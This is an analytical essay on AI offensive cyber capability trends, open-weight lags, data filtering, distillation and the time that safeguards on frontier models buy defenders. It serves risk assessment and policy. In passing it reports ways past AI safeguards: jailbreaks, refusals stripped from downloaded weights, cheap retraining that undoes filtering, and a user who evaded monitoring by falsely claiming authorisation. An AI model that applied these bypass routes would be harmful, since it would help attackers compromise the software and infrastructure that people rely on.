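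AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses the stricter 80 percent standard, by which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the frontier's 80 percent horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted, and the tests became too easy to measure their full ability. Only six tasks in AISI's short suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks, including few of the longest ones, and estimated the times for the rest.

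### What a larger budget buys

A model's horizon also depends on how many tokens the tester lets it use. Lyptus measured horizons of about three hours with a limit of 2 million tokens per task. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that with 10 million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is about 1.8 doublings, so allowing five times as many tokens raised the horizon as much as ten months of progress at Lyptus' rate. An attacker with an older model might make up much of a lag by letting it run longer.

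Results from cyber ranges are less dramatic but support the same conclusion. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on "The Last Ones" and on a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose steadily each time the token budget was multiplied, with no sign of levelling off. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent and required no technical skill from the person running the model.

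Open-weight models make large budgets cheaper. AISI estimated the cost of a 100-million-token range run from the developers' advertised prices:

| Model | Range run | Short task that both models in the pair always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | about $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | about $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | $1.19 | $0.28 |

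For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could pay for about 71 runs of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The extra runs would help a lot if failures were random, but much less if the same step stopped every run. AISI also found that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher token limits. Tests with low token limits may therefore make weaker models look closer to the frontier than they would be in a long, well-funded attack.

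### How far the frontier has moved

In August 2024, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps of "The Last Ones" with a budget of 10 million tokens. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 9.8 steps with the same budget. If a single failure had ended each run, these averages would correspond to success rates of about 63 and 91 percent per step. The best run by any model up to then completed 22 steps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* estimates that this much progress would take an expert about 6 hours, out of 14 for the whole range. AISI later estimated 20 hours for the whole range, which shows how uncertain these times are.

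In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. AISI later tested a newer version, which completed it in 6 of 10 runs, while GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed the industrial range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 runs. The best models of February had averaged fewer than two of its seven steps.

AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest, a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Unlike "The Last Ones", which was guaranteed to have a complete route, Zero Energy required a model to find one that the designers didn't know about.

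The security firm SpecterOps helped to build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The work took five months. AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
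| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. With so few runs, its true success rate could be as low as about 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Even 78 percent would be far above what Mythos Preview achieved on the easier range a few months earlier.

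Both Astra models did original security research during the attacks. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, although Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) mentions AISI's caution that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 94 percent of small network-attack challenges and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in 100 percent, yet their results on Zero Energy were as far apart as possible. A small model that scored 94 percent on short challenges might therefore still be a full generation or more behind on whole attacks.

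A mistake in the set-up made Zero Energy easier than AISI had intended. The models had no login details, but they could reach more internal systems at the start than planned, as if they had already gained a foothold. The result is better evidence about moving through a secure network than about breaking into one from outside. Thesis9 reports that the next version will test the two separately. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models less to search but fewer possible ways in.

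AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both Astra models. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is relevant to the second criterion. Irregular, however, found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two testers may disagree because their targets were not equally well defended.

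### What active defenders would change

No one defended these networks while the models attacked them. "The Last Ones" has no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy has automated security controls, but no security team watched for intruders or responded to them. A model could therefore keep trying after failed attempts until its budget ran out.

On a defended network, failed attempts can give an attacker away. Suppose that a model keeps trying each step until it succeeds, and that each failed try has a chance d of getting it caught and thrown out. The chance that it eventually completes the step is:

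P(step) = p ÷ (p + d × (1 − p))

The table applies this to a 32-step attack in which defenders catch one failed try in ten.

| Success rate per try | One try per step | Unlimited tries, no defenders | Unlimited tries, one failure in ten caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Less than 0.1% | 100% | 13% |
| 80% | Less than 0.1% | 100% | 45% |
| 95% | 19% | 100% | 85% |
| 98% | 52% | 100% | 94% |

Without defenders, all four models eventually finish the attack, but the weaker ones use more tokens. With defenders, the weakest model finishes about one attack in eight and the strongest finishes almost all of them. The detection rate is invented, and real defenders may also notice successful steps. But testing on an undefended range probably makes weak models look closer to the frontier than they would be against a company with a competent security team. Many small organisations have no such team,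 so the undefended results may be realistic for them.

Avoiding detection is also a separate skill, and it has improved less than the others. On Irregular's evasion challenges, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 percent, even though GPT-6 Astra was much better at attacking whole networks.

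## How training choices lengthen or shorten the lag

A model's size limits how much it can store and how long a record it can keep of its work, but developers decide how to use that capacity. By its own measurements, Z.ai more than doubled its model's exploit-writing score without changing the base model. Developers can also limit a model's ability in a subject by keeping that subject out of the training data entirely.

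Choices that hold an ability back affect the lag much less than choices that bring it forward. The lag ends when the first small model reaches the required score, whoever publishes it:

S(s) = min(S₁(s), S₂(s), S₃(s), …)

S₁(s) is the date when the first developer's small models reach score s, S₂(s) is the date for the second developer's, and so on. If four of five developers remove virology from their training data, the lag depends on when the fifth developer's small models reach the score. A single developer can therefore shorten the lag, as can a single user who retrains a published model.

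### Leaving knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, the main test of filtering, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Models of that size fit on a gaming card even at 16 bits per parameter. The researchers had a language model list specialist terms from 24,453 papers on subjects close to biological weapons, then dropped every training document containing at least two of the terms. This removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4 percent in a short final phase. In a milder variant, a second program checked the flagged documents in the final phase and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation.

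O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which a model can score 46 percent by always picking the longest answer. They therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model rated each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. Guessing scores about 25 percent on both versions.

| Training data | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, answers rated separately | Average of four general tests |
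|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Milder filter in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

When the model couldn't compare the answer options, strong filtering reduced its score to chance. When the models could compare them, both filtered models kept half or slightly more of the unfiltered model's margin over chance, perhaps because some answers could still be guessed from the wording. Filtering hardly changed general ability.

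These models were weak. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered one only until it passed 50 percent on the full WMDP-Bio test, whereas Meta's 32-billion-parameter CWM scores 78 percent. The experiment shows that filtering can keep a small model from learning a subject, but not that it would do so in a small model as capable as those of late 2026.

Filtering training data more precisely may remove more dangerous knowledge from a model. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents set the model back much less, to the level of an unfiltered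 model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. Both kinds of filtering worked better as models grew, and the filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams.

Removing only some of the hazardous text from training data may achieve very little. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused an existing filter for hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't cut in this way. This is what one would expect from Allen-Zhu and Li's storage experiments, in which showing models each fact a tenth as often only halved the amount they learned. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, count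 gpt-oss as a case where filtering failed, but add that developers seldom disclose how much data they removed, which makes precise comparisons difficult.

### How long the ignorance lasts

Anyone who downloads a filtered model can try to teach it the missing subject. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, typically fail within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Training on unrelated Wikipedia articles didn't give them the knowledge either, although it quickly undid another safeguard.

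That is a big improvement on earlier methods but still a small obstacle, since 305 million tokens is about one part in 1,800 of the models' original training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the protection would cost less than $100 in computing. The four retraining runs by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours in total on two data-centre chips, which is almost no delay compared with lags of several months.

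The estimate assumes that the user already has the right text. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting it may be the main obstacle, noting that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. But the papers in those datasets came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, so data should be only a weak barrier for published biology, though a stronger one for knowledge that nobody has written down.

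Filtering the training data may be no barrier for specialised biological models. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, and left viral proteins out of the data for some of them. At the largest size, leaving them out clearly worsened predictions about mutations in viral proteins and barely changed predictions about other proteins. Retraining on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80, and most of the relevant sequences are public.

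Developers may be able to make retraining more expensive. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with repeated steps during training that made the model worse at the unwanted subject, again using medicine as the stand-in. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a model with 1 billion parameters then needed over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the models in *Deep Ignorance*, retraining would take about 6 billion tokens, or about 40 passes through the same papers. The computing would still cost only around $1,000 to $2,000.

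A user can also put the information in the prompt instead of retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract with the question. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects, made them worse at using the supplied text. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the text.

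They argue that someone who can find the text gains little from the model, because they could read it themselves. This argument is less convincing for a novice who has the right paper but can't understand it. Still, novices with only the internet scored 5 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, so many people would struggle to find the text. For them, a filtered model is less useful than one that can answer without it.

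### Would filtering work for hacking?

Biology suits filtering of training data because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of facts found in few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why filtering works better for scientific knowledge than for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. Hacking skill is harder to isolate because it relies on the same understanding of programs that a model needs to write and repair them.

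Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment, in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters on general text, code and virology papers, and left out cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. For cybersecurity, they removed research papers on security, networks and operating systems but kept billions of tokens of ordinary code. The filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at predicting text on the removed subjects, and the gap widened as the models grew. On the subjects that were kept, the filtered models were only slightly worse.

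This is weak evidence about hacking. Roland and colleagues averaged the results for the three removed subjects, so the result for cybersecurity may differ from those for nuclear physics and Lisp. They also measured how well the models predicted text, and a model that is bad at predicting cryptography papers might still find a bug in a program. They acknowledge that it may be impossible to separate wanted and unwanted skills cleanly when the two overlap substantially.

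Filtering is also harder when the training data isn't labelled by subject. When half of the data had no subject labels, the filter missed the unlabelled material, and the filtered models predicted text on the supposedly removed subjects as well as an unfiltered model does after 85 percent of its training. Security knowledge is scattered through bug reports, code comments and forum posts, so a filter would probably miss much of it.

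Even a perfect filter might not stop a model from learning to hack, because it can develop the skill through practice on ordinary programming. Z.ai describes the hacking ability of its coding model GLM-5.3 as emergent. To prevent that, a developer might have to weaken the model's programming too, which few would want to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives coding as an example of a skill that is highly valuable for legitimate work but also useful for attacks. Casper and colleagues treat filtering for hacking as an open question.

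I expect a filter to work best on the factual knowledge used in hacking, such as details of industrial equipment or little-known software. It would probably do least to prevent short attacks on familiar kinds of website, which small models already complete almost every time on practice targets.

Roland and colleagues also tested an alternative to filtering that puts knowledge of each sensitive subject in a separate part of the model. A developer could then keep the complete model on its own servers for trusted users and publish a version without those parts, which would deliberately create a lag. However, the method has the same problem with overlapping skills, and the researchers haven't tested it on models above 5 billion parameters.

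### Adding ability after release

Testing a model only as released can miss capabilities that a determined user could add. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI checked for this by giving the 117-billion-parameter version extra training in biology and, separately, in hacking. It assumed a skilled adversary with a computing budget of at least a million dollars. OpenAI published the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* on August 5, 2025.

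Special training improved results more in biology than in hacking. On one set of free-response questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the specially trained version beat the expert baseline of about 20 percent. On three other biology tests, the specially trained version scored a point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one and lower on two. It remained below the expert baseline at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On SecureBio's four tests, its average score was about the same as o3's.

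OpenAI attributes most of this gain to the model no longer refusing and to its use of web search, rather than to new knowledge. The specially trained gpt-oss was generally better at biology than the other open-weight models, but often by a margin too small to be meaningful. OpenAI didn't give its rivals' models the same training, so it probably underestimated what they could do.

The extra training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking. Its score on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges rose, but within the margin of error, and every version stayed below o3. On five simulated networks, all the models scored zero unless they had hints. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but less so for an attacker trying to avoid notice.

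The difference arose partly because gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Web search helped it make progress only 4 percent of the time. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively in general agent skills, so a little more practice on hacking challenges helped less.

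Further training may help much more when a model has more room for improvement. By Z.ai's account, further training alone improved GLM-5.3's exploit writing far more than OpenAI improved gpt-oss's hacking. The comparison is loose because Z.ai is the original developer and may have spent much more. Still, it makes the gpt-oss study a poor guide to how much hacking ability someone could add to an open-weight model in late 2026.

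OpenAI studied the larger gpt-oss model, so its results don't apply directly to the 20-billion-parameter version, which fits on a gaming graphics card. Small models have less room for new facts, but specialised training has already produced some that do very well on parts of biology. They are also cheaper to retrain, so more people can afford to try.

### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, the student model learns only from the text a stronger teacher model generates. If thousands of the teacher's answers break problems into steps, check the results and recover from errors in similar ways, the student gets much more practice at those habits than at recalling a fact that appears in only one answer.

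A rough calculation shows why distillation is an inefficient way to pass on specialist facts. Suppose that a field has 5 million facts, that a model has to see each one 100 times, and that stating a fact takes 20 words:

5,000,000 × 100 × 20 = 10 billion words

To distill rare biological knowledge into a small model, a developer would have to know which questions to ask the teacher model and get all the text containing that knowledge from it. Training on the field's published papers would be easier. Distillation should therefore shorten the lag in reasoning and programming more than the lag in rare biological knowledge.

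Training a model on another model's solutions doesn't always improve its skills. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on an o3 forerunner's successful solutions to hacking challenges. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports no improvement, even when gpt-oss first put the solutions into its own words. The trial was small, and gpt-oss was already well trained, so a weaker model might have learned more.

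### Did distillation make Kimi K3 uneven?

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came within about three months of the frontier in general ability but completed none of the exploits in ExploitBench. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced questions about attacking computers, so Fable's answers would contain plenty of programming but little exploit writing.

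Results on "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated network attack, fit this explanation fairly well. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. Kimi K3 got 60 percent as far as the American models on this attack, but earned only 42 percent of their score on ExploitBench. Attacking a weakly defended network probably depends more on general persistence and computer skills, which a model can learn from harmless answers, than writing exploits does.

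But GLM-5.2 shows a milder version of the same pattern. It made 39 percent of the American models' progress on the network and earned 32 percent of their ExploitBench score. The cause may be something several open-weight developers share, such as less training on exploits. The testers also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so they would have found a gap in exploit writing even if Moonshot AI had used no answers from Claude.

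Anthropic's models also refuse many questions about pathogens, so a model that had learned mainly from their answers should be weak in that area too. Yet Kimi K3 was at or near the top of Reflection's comparison of open-weight models in both pathogen work and molecular biology. It could have learned this from published papers, which teach biology more directly than they teach exploit writing. The result therefore doesn't rule out distillation, but it shows that a student model can do well on subjects its teacher often refuses to discuss.

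If Kratsios meant Claude Fable 5, which was available by June 9, Moonshot AI also had only a few weeks to distill it before Kimi K3 came out in July. That is enough time to influence the last stages of training, but most of the model's knowledge must have come from elsewhere. The present evidence makes it plausible that distillation contributed to the uneven results, but differences in how much each developer trained its model to write exploits explain them at least as well.

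### What limits on distillation could change

A company can make distillation harder by closing accounts that collect answers in bulk, hiding the model's reasoning or offering its best model only to selected customers. How much this would lengthen the lag depends on where the student's teacher comes from. The small-model lag has two parts:

small-model lag = (O(s) − F(s)) + (S(s) − O(s))

The total lag is the open-weight lag plus the further delay before a small model catches up with the large open-weight one. Suppose the first is four months and the second is three. If limits on distillation added three months to the open-weight lag, the total would rise from seven months to ten.

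The second part would stay the same, because the teacher can be an open-weight model. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model was trained on outputs from R1, which anyone could download. Since August 2026, developers have also been able to train small models on outputs from GLM-5.3, which writes exploits without the restrictions that Anthropic puts on Claude. Limits on closed models can therefore delay the first open-weight model with an ability, but they do little to delay the small models that follow.

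They would have no effect on abilities that developers can build by training models on their own practice problems. Programming and short hacking tasks are the most likely examples, because a computer can check the answers. Long attacks might depend more on a good teacher model, since models rarely succeed at them early in training and have little to learn from until they do.

The table summarizes the three choices. Only the filtering results come from small models. The other measurements come from models far too large to run on a gaming card.

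| Choice | Biology facts | Short hacking tasks | Long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving knowledge out | **Measured:** large loss of knowledge in a 6.9-billion-parameter model, cheap to reverse with the right text | **Inferred:** little effect, because ordinary code teaches the same skills | **Inferred:** little effect on planning, some on knowledge of unusual equipment |
| Adding ability after release | **Measured:** gpt-oss about level with o3 on outside tests, mainly through fewer refusals and web search | **Measured:** no clear gain for gpt-oss | **Measured:** gpt-oss still at zero without hints |
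| Learning from a stronger model | **Inferred:** little help with rare facts | **Measured:** no gain in one small trial with gpt-oss. **Inferred:** more help for less thoroughly trained models | **Inferred:** some help, through general skill as an agent |

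## How much time safeguards on frontier models buy

A company can supervise the use of a new AI ability only until someone publishes the weights of another model that has it. In 2026, this took about 20 weeks for the ability to write exploits against well-defended software. That is enough time to repair many flaws in a browser that updates itself, but not in software whose users take months to install a fix. The same delay would help less in biology, where the main defences take longer to build.

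### Which safeguards end when weights appear

Filters, monitoring, account bans and access rules work only while users reach the model through a service the developer controls. Anthropic, for example, banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it found through automated checks and its own investigations. It could not have banned those users if they had been running a downloaded model, because they would not have needed accounts.

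Z.ai screens risky requests to GLM-5.3, monitors the model's work and has trained it to reject malicious tasks, according to a news report by Baptista and Chen. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the trained refusals but can remove them. The screening and monitoring aren't included in the weights, so they are lost unless whoever runs the model adds them again.

A closed developer can also repair a safeguard that fails. Anthropic, for example, invites security researchers to report ways around the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5. The Next Web points out that nobody can recall published weights to patch them, but adds that closed models also have plenty of weaknesses. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, or prompts that get past a model's refusals, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

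Hacking is hard for a company to police even when it fully controls the model. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a man of modest skill who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of the rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. He had claimed the work was authorised. Uren argues that criminal hacking and legitimate security work look the same unless the company knows the user's intent.

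Stricter filters also stop defenders. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes how Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused a software team's security requests. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, met similar refusals when it tried to defend itself against an accidental attack from OpenAI, so it used GLM-5.2 instead.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that, as one safeguard, Anthropic and OpenAI make organisations register before they can use the models most capable of writing exploits. This lets the companies check who users are instead of guessing their intentions, but it works only while no comparable model can be downloaded.

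### How GLM-5.2 handled dangerous requests

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, measured the refusals built into GLM-5.2's weights. It ran the downloaded model on its own servers without adding filters, as a private user would. It compared the results with those of American models that had their developers' filters switched on, as in the public versions.

For hacking, CAISI wrote 30 requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI applied the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which tended to make its answers less detailed.

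But GLM-5.2 never refused when the requests didn't sound malicious, in a test of ten exploit-writing tasks from ExploitBench, each up to 300 turns long. Attackers don't have to state a criminal purpose, so the refusals in the first test offer little protection against anyone who words a request carefully.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI scored whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answer was right, so the test measures willingness to help rather than how useful the help would be.

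All these figures understate how easily someone could misuse the model, because CAISI didn't test versions with the refusals removed. GLM-5.3's refusals seem even weaker. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic got past them 64 to 100 percent of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

### Time bought and time needed

The protection that frontier-only safeguards provide can be written as a sum:

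time bought = L + A − F

L is the open-weight lag, counted to the day anyone can download the weights. A is the delay before attackers start using the new model, and F is any time within that period when the safeguards on closed models fail.

The delay before attackers take an interest is short. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), published nine days after GLM-5.2's release, cites a security consultant who said hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get around the model's refusals. These discussions aren't attacks, and a large model takes some effort to set up, so A is probably between days and a few months.

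Failures are harder to count, because a safeguard can fail for one user and work for the next. The hacker in Uren's article had hardly any trouble with the safeguards of two leading companies. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria use AI, mostly closed models, to plan attacks. The weakest safeguards also matter more than the average, because an attacker refused by one company can try another with a comparable model.

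How useful this time is depends on how long defenders need. They have to find a software flaw, write a fix, release it and get users to install it. Anthropic studied Firefox patches and found a median of 19 days between a fix entering the source code and its release to users. It calls this fast, because flaws in business software typically take many weeks or months to fix.

Suppose that defenders have 143 days, that releasing a fix takes 19 days as at Firefox, and that a company takes another 90 to install it:

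143 − 19 − 90 = 34

If users took 90 days to install updates, only flaws found and fixed in the first 34 days would be closed in time. If they installed updates within a week, defenders could keep finding and fixing flaws until day 117. Both installation times are invented, but they show why the same head start can be more than enough for a browser and nearly useless for a factory's control software.

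Fixes that are published but not yet installed can also leave people worse off. GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits within two days, so a fix published late in the head start may expose more people than it protects if users won't install it for three months.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Claude Mythos Preview is the best case so far for testing this account, because Anthropic restricted it specifically to give defenders time.

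| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since April 7 |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview | 0 |
| June 16 | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2's weights | 70 |
| August 14 | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 but holds back its weights | 129 |
| About August 28 | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights | 143 |
| Late October | Many critical flaws become public within a short time | About 200 |

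Anthropic shared Mythos through Project Glasswing, a consortium of several dozen organisations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase among its members. A week later, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model for defensive work. Willison describes it as OpenAI's answer to Mythos.

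How soon an open-weight model became comparable to Mythos depends on the skill being compared. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos at finding flaws, and argues that this undermined the case for restricting Mythos. But in CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 earned less than half of Mythos Preview's score for exploiting flaws. Mythos's head start in finding flaws may therefore have lasted 70 days or less, while its head start in exploiting them lasted until GLM-5.3.

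The hosting company Donweb reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12 percent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 percent), close enough to treat the two as equal at this task. Two weeks of the 143 days passed because Z.ai chose to wait. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company needed time to strengthen its protections.

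### What defenders did with the time

Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Mozilla made 14 months' worth of security fixes in 30 days, including one for a 20-year-old bug, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. The security company Palo Alto Networks said frontier models had done a year's worth of testing for weaknesses in under three weeks.

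Public records show the same burst of activity. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 2.4 times as many serious flaws in April as the 2025 average, and about 3.6 times as many in May.

It isn't clear how much of this was due to the model. Epoch AI points out that Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked library for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Its clearest advantages were judging how serious a flaw was and raising fewer false alarms overall, both of which save human time.

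If the results came mostly from money and attention, defenders could have started earlier. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US congressional subcommittee that Mythos was in line with a trend visible for almost two years. He heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. Epoch AI disagrees about exploit writing, estimating that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend, with a range of 3 to 13 months. The two views are easier to reconcile on finding flaws, because Epoch AI thinks earlier models were already very good at it.

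The head start was also interrupted. In June, Anthropic took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline in a dispute with the US government over how serious a jailbreak was. SecureWorld reports that the government let Mythos 5 return after about two weeks, for roughly 100 vetted American organisations, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Defenders therefore lost the newer model for about two of the 20 weeks while a possible hole in the safeguards was being closed.

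Most organisations were never in Glasswing. Meserole worries most about small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government, which skilled attackers may have ignored as not worth the effort. These operators benefit when Microsoft or Cisco fixes a product they use, but only if someone installs the update. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls Anthropic's restrictions excessive and probably counterproductive for security in the long run.

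Governments were slower to act than the large software companies. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in late June that AI was only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. GLM-5.2 had been released six days earlier. Political infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure the risk were slowing preparations.

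### The surge in October

So many critical flaws in widely used software became public in October that people began to call it "Black October". The affected software included GitLab, and researchers named one of the flaws PHP2Shell. GLM-5.3's weights had been released about eight weeks earlier, but the timing alone doesn't establish that the model was responsible.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes the disclosures as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. His best guess is that work behind the scenes has sped up, with more people and money going into fixing flaws. That could explain part of the surge, since defenders who search harder find more flaws to disclose. Delays in record-keeping may also have contributed, since flaws reach the public lists some time after their discovery, according to Epoch AI.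 Some of October's disclosures could therefore date from searches that began before GLM-5.3 existed.

GLM-5.3 also gave a strong tool to independent researchers and criminals outside the closed companies' programmes. A count of disclosures can't separate these explanations, because it includes flaws no matter who found them. It would help to know how many of the flaws attackers were already exploiting at the time of disclosure. Lambert mentions a rise in reported hacks and a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but doesn't treat the theft as good evidence because the cryptocurrency industry has a long history of hacks.

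### Would an open Mythos have been survivable?

Lambert, whose newsletter Interconnects covers open-weight models, has changed his emphasis more than once. In his post *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he already conceded that an open model as capable as Mythos was a harder case than earlier scares, because weaknesses in computer systems exist now, while the biological risks people feared from GPT-4 were more hypothetical.

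On October 6, he went further in the other direction, concluding that if Mythos itself had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden jump in danger. GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos' level and its weights had been public for over a month, yet he saw little evidence that much had changed. Others had warned of crippled infrastructure, a testable prediction that he expected to fail.

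After the October disclosures, he and Florian Brand asked whether they had been wrong in an October 25 podcast, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*. Five days later, he wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He now thinks "fine" is a poor word for the expensive and difficult change he expects in how the industry maintains its software.

Some of the warnings Lambert was answering were very strong. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic had written that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted that attackers would have a huge supply of unknown flaws in almost all software, and that this would cause chaos. Lambert considers Mowshowitz's warning more reasonable,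 though he says the chaos has so far been confined to companies that run large digital products.

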